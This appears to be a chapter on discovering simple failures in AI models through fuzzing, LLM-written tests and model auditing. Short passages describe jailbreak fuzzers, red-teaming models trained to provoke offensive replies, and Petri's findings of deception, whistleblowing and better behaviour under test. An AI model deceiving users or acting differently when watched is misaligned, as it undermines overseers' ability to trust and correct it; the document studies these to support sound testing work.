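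An evaluator can notice this problem by tracking failures other people report after the list is finished. If five of the next twenty don't fit any of its rows, the list is missing a lot. If all twenty fit, that is reassuring only if the people reporting them have different habits from the person who wrote the list.

Templates have a different weakness because they test an ability in very few wordings. Ribeiro and colleagues used two templates to check whether models could tell "before" from "after". RoBERTa failed 34.4% of the time on one and never on the other, while BERT failed almost every case of both. Either template alone would have misrepresented RoBERTa's ability. Tang found the same unevenness in newer models. Within a single type of failure, all eight models always solved some questions and never solved others.

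The warning sign is a large difference in results between templates in the same cell. To detect it, an evaluator needs several templates per cell, ideally written by different people, and should report how many of them the model fails.

Published tests also lose their value once developers train on them. A sign of this is that a model does much better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind. A generator makes this easy to check because it can produce questions that no model has seen. But developers can also train on the generator's output. A model that has been trained on a million generated counting questions may really have learned to count and still be unable to find the second-to-last item in a list. New questions from the same generator would not reveal that, so the evaluator also has to test related abilities for which no public generator exists.

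## Fuzzing: testing with random and mutated inputs

A list of abilities to test covers only what its author thought of. In fuzzing, a program generates the inputs, so some tests use inputs that no evaluator would have thought to try. Fuzzing could have found the strings that ChatGPT failed to repeat, for example. The truly weird ones made up about one in 380 of GPT-3's tokens, so asking ChatGPT to repeat 1,200 randomly drawn tokens would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one. A linguist choosing 1,200 interesting words would probably have missed them all, because no one would think to include a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

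### Random characters and Unix programs

Fuzzing got its name from a project that began in 1988 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to the commands. The researcher expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned this accident into an experiment. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, sometimes including control characters that don't print. Scripts fed these streams to 88 utilities, everyday programs such as text editors, on several versions of Unix. A program failed if it crashed or hung (stopped responding). The researchers did not check whether its output was correct.

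Between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed on each fully tested system, including vi and emacs, the most popular screen editors of the time. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing, had a failure rate of 24.5%, about the same as the best of the other systems.

The random characters broke assumptions that programmers had made without checking them. A sorting program called tsort set aside room for 50 characters per word and never checked that a word would fit. A program for typesetting equations expected only ordinary text characters, and treated some others as negative numbers. The command shell csh crashed on this input:

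`!o%8f`

In the input "!o%8f", the exclamation mark tells csh to repeat the last command that began with "o%8f". There was no such command, so csh put the text into an error message. The function that printed the message then treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but csh had not supplied one. Someone testing only command history or only error messages would have had no reason to type both an exclamation mark and a number format.

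Miller and colleagues say that experienced programmers already knew about most of these mistakes. The most common one was running past the end of an array, a fixed block of memory.

### The same test thirty years later

When Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) repeated the test, the systems had become more reliable but still failed often. In 2000 the group sent random mouse and keyboard events to Windows programs, and at least 45% of the programs crashed or hung, according to Miller and Cooksey's later study of Apple computers.

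By 2020 fuzzing was standard practice in software security, and far more powerful tools existed. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, went back to the simple version and ran it on three current systems:

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| MacOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |

Utilities had failed at a rate of 9% on Linux in 1995 and 7% on MacOS in 2006. But the new inputs were up to a thousand times longer, and nine of the utilities failed only on inputs larger than any in the earlier studies. So the rates are poor evidence that the software got worse, but they show that simple bugs remained.

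Some of the inputs that exposed these bugs were very simple:

| Program | Input that broke it | Flaw present since |
|---|---|---|
| bison | A single carriage return | 2012 |
| look | A file that starts with a zero byte | 2004 |
| make | More opening than closing parentheses | 2016 |
| checknr | Too many opening markers without closing ones | 1994 |

The flaw in ctags, which indexes program code, also dates from 1994. One loop copies characters without checking that there is room for them. A second loop a few lines later does the same job but includes the check, so the programmer evidently knew about the danger.

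These flaws survived for up to 26 years, although the test that exposes them was free, public and easy to run for nearly all of that time. Fuzz could find them without anyone thinking to try a carriage return or a zero byte, but apparently nobody ran it regularly. Miller and colleagues argue that making fuzz part of each system's release process would have prevented most of the failures.

A hang is harder to recognize than a crash, because a slow program can look as if it has hung. The researchers waited five minutes before suspecting a hang. The calculator dc seemed to hang but finished after six hours. Three of 14 utilities rewritten in the newer language Rust also appeared to hang, and at least two of those were only extremely slow.

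### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Random characters often don't get far into a program. In 1995, when the Wisconsin group sent them to programs with windows and menus, most of the tests exercised only the code that reads incoming messages. Messages with a valid structure but random contents reached deeper and exposed more bugs.

Coverage-guided fuzzing finds valid structure by trial and error. *American Fuzzy Lop*, or AFL, is a widely used tool that works this way. In outline, and partly following the slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, its steps are:

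1. Start with a few valid inputs, known as seeds.
2. Pick one and mutate it, for example by changing a byte, deleting a block or joining it to part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record each jump from one place in the code to another.
4. If the program crashes, save the input for a person to examine.
5. If the input caused a jump that no earlier input had caused, add it to the seeds.
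6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 can save a lot of work. Suppose a program checks whether its input begins with FUZZ, one letter at a time, and stops at the first wrong letter. Each byte has 256 possible values, so four random bytes spell FUZZ about once in 4.3 billion tries. An input that begins with F gets one step further than the others, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps it and mutates it. If the fuzzer always mutates its best input, and each mutation sets one of the four bytes, picked at random, to a random value, each new letter takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries and the whole word takes about 4,100.

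If the program compares all four letters in a single step, matching only some of them causes no new jump, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once. Even so, Google found more than 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser over eight years with fuzzers that use this kind of feedback.

### Comparing programs that should agree

A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss a wrong answer from a program that keeps running. Differential testing catches some of these errors without anyone needing to know the right answer. It gives the same input to several programs that should produce the same output and looks for differences.

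*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) applied fuzzing to compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. A tool called Csmith writes a random program in the C language. Several compilers translate it, and a script runs the translated versions and compares what they print. If two compilers agree and a third differs, the third is probably wrong.

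Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In one case that comes close to a simple failure, a short program set one number to 1 and another to 255, then checked whether the first was greater. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned true.

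Compilers come with large collections of fixed tests, written by people who know the compilers well. Yang and colleagues think Csmith succeeded partly because it combined language features in ways those tests rarely do. It even found bugs in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. Those bugs were all in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

It is difficult to generate random programs that have exactly one right answer. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined and 52 more where compilers may choose between several results. If compilers disagreed over one of these, it wouldn't prove that any of them had a bug, so Csmith has to avoid them, and doing so accounts for most of its complexity. A fuzzer can also have blind spots. Csmith left out strings and numbers with decimal points, among other features, so it could run indefinitely without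 finding a bug in how a compiler handles strings.

### Cheap random tests and careful ones

Random testing looks wasteful because it repeats some kinds of input and skips others. An alternative is partition testing, in which a tester divides the input space into classes and tests at least one input from each. CheckList's grid of abilities is an informal example.

Suppose a model has ten abilities that users need equally often, and one of them is completely broken. Asking one question per ability is certain to expose the problem, while ten questions drawn at random have a 65% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9^10). Reaching 95% takes 29 random questions.

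Real classes are less tidy. In 1984 Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos simulated 25 or 50 classes with one test each. Tests failed less than 5% of the time in most classes and almost always in a few. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, report that in one case it took 32 random tests to match 25 partition tests. They found such results so counterintuitive that they varied the model's assumptions, but random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation they tried.

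Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains a clear advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. A tester who suspects a particular piece of code can do this by testing that code more. But evaluators tend to expect failures on hard questions, so their suspicions are least useful for finding simple failures.

Random tests are also cheaper, because nobody has to design each one. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out how much this matters. They compared random testing with an ideal careful tester who knows exactly which inputs behave alike and never tests the same kind twice. Let x be the share of all inputs that belong to a kind somebody has tested. To reach x sooner than random testing, the careful tester can take at most about

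1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

times as long per test, where e is about 2.718. For x = 90% this comes to 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a careful one must take less than 41.

An example based on theirs shows when each approach works better. Users ask a model 1,000 kinds of question equally often, and the model always fails on 15 of them. A random test takes one minute, and a careful test takes two.

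| Minutes spent | Failures found by random tests | Failures found by careful tests |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 800 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 1,600 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 15.0 |

These are averages. Random testing is ahead for the first 1,600 minutes, but it slows down as more of its tests repeat earlier ones. The careful tester keeps a steady pace and finds everything by minute 2,000.

This assumes that the careful tester's list includes all 1,000 kinds. If it leaves out 300, and failures are as common among those as among the rest, careful testing stops at an average of 10.5 failures after 1,400 minutes. Random testing has found 11.3 by then and is ahead throughout.

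Careful tests find failures much faster than random ones when the failure region is rare among random inputs and somebody has a reason to look there. A tester drawing 15-puzzle boards at random would need about nine million for a 95% chance of including one within twenty moves of the solution, which would take 25 hours at a hundred boards a second. Someone who wonders whether the model can finish a nearly solved puzzle can set one up by hand in a minute.

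Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random tests and switching to careful ones once those would cover more new kinds per minute. In the example, that happens after about 693 minutes, when random tests have covered half of the 1,000 kinds. Careful tests of the other 500 take 1,000 minutes, so covering every kind takes about 1,700 minutes instead of the 2,000 needed with careful tests alone. An evaluator won't know the number of kinds in advance, but can track how often random tests still find something new. When that becomes rare, the evaluator should look at what the generator has not produced and write those tests by hand.

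### What replaces a crash

A language model that receives nonsense usually still produces fluent text. A fuzzer for language models therefore needs another oracle, and there are several to choose from:

- The program that writes the question can also work out the answer, as with randomly generated lists of words.
- The fuzzer can run invariance tests on harmlessly mutated questions.
- Several models can answer the same question, with a person checking the cases where they disagree.
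- A simple rule can flag empty answers, endless repetition or a broken format.

Voting is less reliable for models than for compilers, which follow a shared written standard. Models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes. On Elorian's library-shelf question, three leading models gave the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have marked it as right. Disagreement between models is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

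Suppose an evaluator has tested Qwen 2.5-32B on lists of ten common words, which the model counts perfectly. A fuzzer could take one of those lists and randomly add a word, remove one, replace one or shuffle the order. It can also update the right answer, because adding a word raises the count by one and shuffling leaves it unchanged. A quarter of the mutations produce a list of eleven words, which the model gets wrong 95% of the time. The fuzzer would probably expose the failure within a few tries, even though it isn't designed to target odd lengths.

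### What replaces code coverage

A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, so code coverage can't show which inputs are new. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used neuron coverage instead. A neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, counts as covered when some test input pushes its activity above a set threshold. DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and adjusted an input until the networks disagreed and a new neuron became active. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered correctly in a road scene but headed for the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

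*TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) was closer to AFL. It kept a mutated input if the input produced a pattern of network activity far enough from every earlier pattern. It found inputs that caused numerical errors, and inputs on which a network and a lower-precision copy of it gave different outputs.

Covering more neurons may not help to find more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that raising coverage led to detecting fewer defects and producing less natural images. Coloured static may activate many neurons that no photograph would, but a failure on it hardly matters to users.

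Outsiders can't see the neurons of chat models that run on a company's servers, but they can use the models' answers as a guide. If a model answers one question correctly in all five tries and another in only three of five, the second is the better seed, because a small change to it is more likely to produce a consistent failure. The trained Go adversaries relied on a similar signal, since their training rewarded whatever won games. This approach works only when accuracy declines gradually as inputs get closer to a failure. Qwen 2.5-32B scored perfectly at ten words and failed at eleven, so its answers at ten words wouldn't help a tester find the failure.

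### What fuzzing has found in language models

Much of the published work on fuzzing language models looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. *GPTFuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from human-written jailbreaks, has a language model rewrite them, and keeps the versions that work. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) makes a similar search more efficient. These tools show that AFL's loop can work on text, but they reveal little about simple failures, which occur on ordinary questions such as how many names are on a list.

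For ordinary use, the better evidence comes from studies that generate random questions with known answers, though the researchers don't call this fuzzing. Ait Hou and colleagues found the odd-length failure this way in 2026, and Malek and colleagues used random generators in 2025 to find where models fail at counting and word problems. In both studies, people chose the kind of task and a program filled in the details, so randomness could help show which lists a model miscounts only after someone had thought to test lists.

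A program that chose every character at random would rarely produce a question. The phrase "how many items are in this list" is 31 characters long, and typing letters and spaces at random would produce it about once in 10^44 tries. Fuzzers for language models therefore have to work from templates or mutate real questions, and both methods limit which inputs they can produce.

Mutation can also change the right answer without anyone noticing. Deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a fruit?" reverses the question. If the fuzzer still grades against the old answer, it will report a correct response as a failure. Before the full run, an evaluator can check a random sample of fifty mutated questions against their expected answers. If five no longer match, roughly a tenth of the tests are faulty, and those tests could account for all of a model's 10% failure rate.

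### Reaching a flaw without triggering it

Fuzzing can also run flawed code millions of times and still miss the flaw. FFmpeg, a free library that many browsers, phones and streaming services use to handle video, had such a flaw for 16 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found the flaw by another method.

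*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw works. A frame of video consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means "no slice yet". Ordinary frames have only a few slices, so the marker causes no trouble. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty place as part of that slice, writes outside its own memory and crashes.

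Five million runs with a handful of slices each are therefore close to a single test repeated five million times. Coverage guidance helps little here. AFL records roughly how often each jump occurs, but it treats all counts above 127 as the same, so it gets no useful signal on the way from 128 slices to 65,536. A generator that pushed every quantity to an extreme might have triggered the crash.

Csmith's random programs exposed hundreds of bugs that the compilers' own tests had missed, yet they did not reach significantly more of the compilers' code than those tests did, according to jifengwu2k's (2022) summary of the study in *Paper Reading*. The old tests had already run much of the same code, but with inputs that didn't make it fail.

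Mythos Preview works more like a human reviewer. It reads the source code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. A tool that detects illegal memory access serves as the oracle, so a wrong guess doesn't count as a find. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a number of other flaws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look good, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers thanked the company for working patches.

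The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it an impossible sequence number. It had survived years of expert review, but it is weaker evidence about fuzzing, because Carlini and colleagues describe only FFmpeg as heavily fuzzed. They made a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but they rightly say this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

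Broader evidence comes from about a thousand open-source projects that a service called OSS-Fuzz fuzzes continuously. In one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, caused about 250 to 275. Several crashes can share one cause, so the number of separate flaws may be lower, but continuous fuzzing had clearly left many to find.

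An evaluator can make the same mistake with an AI model. Someone who tested Qwen 2.5-32B's counting on a million lists of ten common words would find no errors. A fuzzing report should therefore state the range of each setting it varied, such as list length, type of word and phrasing of the question, and the number of tests at each value. A reader who saw that all the lists had ten words would then know to try other lengths.

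## Having AI models write the tests

A fuzzer can fill in a template or mutate a question, but somebody has to supply the template or the question first. A language model can write both, and it can write easy questions in bulk. Systems that use models this way run a loop:

1. A test writer, which is itself a language model, proposes some questions.
2. The target, meaning the model under test, answers them.
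3. An oracle grades the answers.
4. A program groups failures that look alike.
5. The test writer proposes more questions, guided by the results so far.

The loop resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, except that it builds on inputs that caused failures rather than inputs that reached new code. It is therefore good at finding failures similar to those it has already found. Whether these include simple failures depends on the questions it starts from and on what it rewards.

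### Early versions

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to learn where it does. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to red-team a chatbot. They gave the model the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and had it continue the list until they had half a million questions. Another model, trained to recognize offensive text, flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies.

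They then trained the test writer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward, in this case questions that drew offensive replies from the chatbot. The most aggressive version got an offensive reply to over 40% of its questions. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had led it to keep rewording one question that worked well, which asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

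In a follow-up at Anthropic later that year, Perez and a larger team had models write 154 sets of test questions. Some of these showed that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinion. Tests for sycophancy therefore existed more than two years before OpenAI launched its sycophantic update without one.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a system in which an AI model proposes tests and a user throws out bad ones, sorts the rest and steers the model towards better ones. Across eight tasks, AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing methods did.

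### ProbeLLM: new topics or known weak spots

More recent systems work without the person. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that treats testing as a search with a limited budget. The system starts with benchmark questions that the target got wrong, then creates each new test by either exploring or refining. To explore, it groups the questions so far by topic, picks a typical one from each group, and asks the test writer for a question unlike any of them. To refine, it has the test writer change a detail in one question, such as a name or a property.

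The program decides which earlier question to build on by giving each one a score:

score = failure rate + β √(ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of tests already built on that question, N is the total built on all the questions being compared, and β sets how strongly the search favours questions with few tests. Suppose 30 of the 50 tests built on question A failed, and 1 of the 5 built on question B. With β = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88 and B scores 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.10, so the next test builds on B, even though A has the higher failure rate. With β = 0.5, the next test would build on A.

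The test writer, GPT-5.2 in most of the experiments, can run Python code and search the web to work out the right answer. At the end, a program groups the failures, and a language model describes what each group has in common. The model receives typical failures and borderline ones, with each borderline failure paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs help show where a failure region ends. For Qwen 2.5-32B's counting, a good pair would be a list of ten common words and a list of eleven.

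With a budget of 100 tests per benchmark, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions ProbeLLM developed from MMLU. The failure rate was 67% with AutoDetect, an earlier system, and 46% with PAIR, a tool for writing jailbreaks. A high failure rate can come from rewording one failure, so the number of groups of similar failures is better evidence. About 240 of Llama's failures on existing benchmarks fell into 4 groups, while about the same number from ProbeLLM fell into 19.

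Few of the failures that Huang and colleagues describe are simple. In one, a model designs a library database that stores authors' names in two places. In another, a model makes a mistake in a long chain of operations on 32-bit numbers. One group of GPT-5.2's failures concerned hyperfine splitting, an effect in spectroscopy. Most people could neither write nor check these tests. The score doesn't favour easy questions, and much of the starting material was academic. But one of the five starting benchmarks covers everyday common sense, and Llama got 75% of the questions derived from it wrong, so the search may well have found simple failures that aren't among the examples.

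Five human reviewers judged 93.6% of the answer keys to be correct. The faulty keys are likely to account for a larger share of a better model's reported failures. GPT-5.2 got 29% of its questions wrong on average, so if every faulty key counted against it, about 22% of its reported failures would be mistakes in the tests. For Llama, which got 86% wrong, the share would be about 7%.

### AuditDM: a reward for disagreement

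*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains its test writer, whereas ProbeLLM only prompts one. Its system, AuditDM, tests models on questions about images. The test writer is a small vision model called the auditor. Given a photograph, the auditor writes a question about it, an instruction for editing it, or a description from which an image generator makes an altered version. The target and several other models then answer. Training rewards the auditor when the target's answer differs in meaning from the one the other models agree on, so it needs no answer key.

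Liu and colleagues tested the auditor before and after training, with 20,000 attempts each time against PaliGemma2-3B, a small open model from Google. The share of attempts that exposed an error rose from 21.4% to 91.1%. They had told the untrained version to write questions that would be challenging for vision models, so rewarding the auditor for actual failures worked far better than asking it for difficult questions.

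The 91.1% is probably too high. Two stronger models supplied the right answers, and people settled their disagreements. But Liu and colleagues separately checked by hand 1,000 questions on which the target and the other models disagreed, and only 81.3% exposed a real error. In 11.5% both answers were acceptable, and 7.2% couldn't be answered from the image. If the two samples were similar, an overall rate of 91.1% would mean the target was wrong more often when the other models agreed with it than when they disagreed. Even so, the improvement from 21.4% is large.

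AuditDM found simple failures. The 3B model had trouble reading clocks, comparing sizes and understanding signs. The 28B version was worse than the 3B model at counting and recognizing colours, and more prone to describing things that weren't there. An evaluator who assumed that the larger model could do everything the smaller one could would have skipped those tests. The auditor also found failed invariance tests, in which small edits that had nothing to do with the question changed the larger model's answer.

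Its instructions asked only for a question that someone could answer from what is visible in the image, which probably helped keep the questions simple. But the target models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how many such failures the best current models have.

### A questioner with a reward for variety

Neither a high failure rate nor a reward for disagreement keeps a test writer from repeating itself. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, therefore also rewarded variety. Their questioner writes two questions about each of 1,000 everyday photographs. A larger model, the verifier, decides whether each question is clear and answerable and whether the target's answer is wrong. In outline, the reward is

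a × (newness of meaning + rarity of opening words) × valid × wrong − b × invalid

where "valid", "wrong" and "invalid" are each 1 or 0, and a and b are fixed weights. A question earns nothing unless it is valid and the target gets it wrong. Newness compares it with earlier questions that the target got wrong about the same photograph. Rarity is 1/(1 + c), where c is how often its first two words have already appeared among the recorded questions, so an opening that has appeared nine times earns a tenth of what a fresh one does.

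Jain and colleagues also trained questioners without some of these terms:

| Reward for a valid question the target gets wrong | Failure rate | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variety terms | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Newness of meaning | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Newness and rare openings | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

The questioner whose questions had the highest failure rate tested the fewest skills, because it relied on a few patterns, such as questions starting with "How many". Someone comparing search methods by failure rate alone would have picked this questioner.

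The full version also beat the methods that used no reinforcement learning, none of which had a failure rate above 39.9% or tested more than 109 skills. The 126 and 109 are counts of skills tested, such as recognizing logos or comparing parts of an object, although Jain and colleagues describe them as failures in their conclusion. The target often answered questions about these skills correctly. The grading was rough, since the model that produced the final scores agreed with human raters 75% of the time on whether an answer was wrong. The human ratings still confirmed that the trained questioner caused more real failures.

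The questions became more complex during training. Early ones were short and asked about counts or kinds of object, while later ones described objects indirectly, such as a traffic light just left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A person looking at the photograph could still answer these, but it would take a while, and more of the answers would be debatable. The average change was small, from 3.06 skills needed per question for an untrained questioner to 3.30 for the trained one. An evaluator who uses such a system should keep the questions from every stage of training and read the shortest failures first.

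Some of the weaknesses it found were simple. All three targets, including the largest, got roughly half or more of the questions about signs and logos wrong. But the trained questioners missed six skills that simpler methods had tested. One was detecting clouds, where the target failed about 17% of the time. Rewarding questioners for finding failures steers them away from abilities that mostly work, which in the best current models include nearly all the simple ones.

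### Tools that look for misbehaviour

Similar loops can test for bad conduct instead of wrong answers. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which an AI agent tests a model in invented scenarios that unfold over several turns. Anthropic automated this work because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. In a first run on 14 leading models, Petri found problems in every one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that these problems included deception and whistleblowing.

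A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this and 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 introduced an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. It also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri covers many. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed the project to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

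Most of Petri's documented findings are not simple failures, because judging whether a model has deceived someone can take careful reading. Sycophancy, which Petri also tests for, is closer to a simple failure because it is easier to recognize. Petri's format would also suit simple failures that appear only after several turns, such as forgetting a name the user gave earlier. Test awareness is probably a smaller problem for these failures, because a model that forgets names will usually do so whether or not it suspects a test.

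### Whether models share blind spots

The main objection to all of these systems is that a test writer may have the same weaknesses as its target. The test writer might never propose a test that would expose those weaknesses, or the model that grades the answers might make the same mistake as the target and mark a wrong answer as right.

Most of the measurements concern shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard with 71 models, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another with 349 models, against 13% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched.

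Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right.

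Shared mistakes distort grading. Suppose a judge without an answer key reads 100 wrong answers and would have got 50 of those questions wrong itself. If it would have made the same mistake on 60% of those 50, it marks about 30 of the 100 answers as right. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate.

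Voting among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The same results are more encouraging for an evaluator who looks for questions on which models disagree and has a person settle them. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, so for about five in six of its mistakes, some other model had the right answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found only 160 that every model got wrong. Even on those, the models did not always choose the same option. The drawback is that 15 models will disagree about many questions, so the person will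 have a lot to read.

All four studies used multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, rather than simple tasks. They may also overstate how much models share mistakes, because some wrong options tempt everyone, and when the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share an error. But models can share simple failures too, as they did on Elorian's library-shelf question.

### Tests that nobody proposes

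There is less evidence on whether models leave out the same tests, but Kim and colleagues cite two studies which suggest that models' ideas are narrow. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. A 2024 study found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had trained on, and that making its output more random didn't help. Running the same test writer again, or adding a second one, may therefore produce fewer new ideas than adding another person.

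People and models also write different tests. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with ones that paid workers had written to provoke a chatbot. Thirty-six percent of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained test writer and at most 19% of those from the trained ones. Someone who used only one source would have missed many failures that the other exposed.

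However, a test writer doesn't have to be able to pass its own tests. A model that miscounts eleven words can still write a program that builds lists of every length and records the right count. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the questioner and the target started as copies of the same small model. After training, the questioner exposed errors with nearly half of its valid questions, with a larger model as the verifier. A shared weakness therefore does the most harm when the test writer leaves the ability out of its tests, or when only a similar model can grade the answer.

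### What reduces the overlap

Using a test writer from a different model family helps only a little. On the leaderboard with 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised the rate of shared mistakes by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

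The test writer can also be a weaker model, since less accurate models share fewer mistakes with the best ones. AuditDM's auditor had 4 billion parameters and found failures in a model seven times its size. In ProbeLLM, GPT-5.2 got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when an older Llama model did. But someone has to read a sample of the failures to tell whether Llama was better at targeting GPT-5.2's weaknesses or just wrote worse questions and answer keys.

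Working out the reference answers with tools helps more, because a program that counts words doesn't share a model's trouble with counting. It also makes grading easier. ProbeLLM's judge had a reference answer to compare with, and human reviewers agreed with the judge in every case they checked.

Failures that people have already reported make good starting questions for a search like ProbeLLM's. An evaluator could give it a hundred user complaints, or the published prompts from Humanity's First Exam, and have it vary each one. The search would then start from simple failures instead of academic questions, but still only from the kinds of failure that somebody had noticed.

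### Keeping the questions simple

None of the three systems rewards a question for being easy. An evaluator could favor easy questions by discarding any that an untrained person can't answer within, say, twenty seconds, or by multiplying the reward by a simplicity score. A judge model could assign the scores, but a person should check some of them, since models are poor at predicting what people find difficult.

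It also makes sense to run a first round that tests many abilities equally, before chasing failures. For example, the evaluator could ask several models and a primary school teacher for 200 things that a ten-year-old can do, and have a model write a question generator for each. Thirty questions per ability comes to 6,000 runs. If the target fails 10% of the time at one of these abilities, thirty independent questions have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9^30). A second round can then use the loop to search around the failures. This plan is an inference from the results above, and none of the three studies tried it.

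ProbeLLM's tests cost less than ten cents each, so 500 cost under $50. Training an auditor is more expensive. Liu and colleagues needed 29 hours on 16 high-end processors to train one, which is hard to justify while cheaper prompting still finds new failures.

### Signs that the loop has gone wrong

Repetition is the easiest problem to spot. If the failure rate keeps rising while the number of groups of failures stays the same, the test writer is probably rewording a failure it has already found. Counting the most common words and openings among the failures takes a minute and would have exposed the "invisible" questions. The number of groups is only a rough guide because it depends on how the program forms them. Even ProbeLLM's grouping left 37% of Llama's cases outside any group.

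An evaluator can detect drift by plotting the average question length for each round and reading the ten shortest and ten longest failures from the latest round. If a reader has to work out even the short ones on paper, the search is no longer finding simple failures.

Faulty answer keys are harder to notice because the failures they produce look like real ones. An evaluator can estimate how common they are by applying the spot check used for mutated questions to a random sample of the reported failures.

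A loop that finds no failures may just have a poor test writer. An evaluator can check this by planting a few known failures in a model and seeing whether the loop finds them.

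## Crowds, contests and bug bounties

Different models tend to produce similar ideas, so an evaluator who wants unfamiliar tests may do better to ask people. Outsiders don't share the evaluator's assumptions, and they use models for other things, such as splitting a restaurant bill or checking a knitting pattern, so they try inputs that an evaluator would not. Austin Carson, who helped organize a large public contest in 2023, told KQED that people from different backgrounds use language and think problems through differently.

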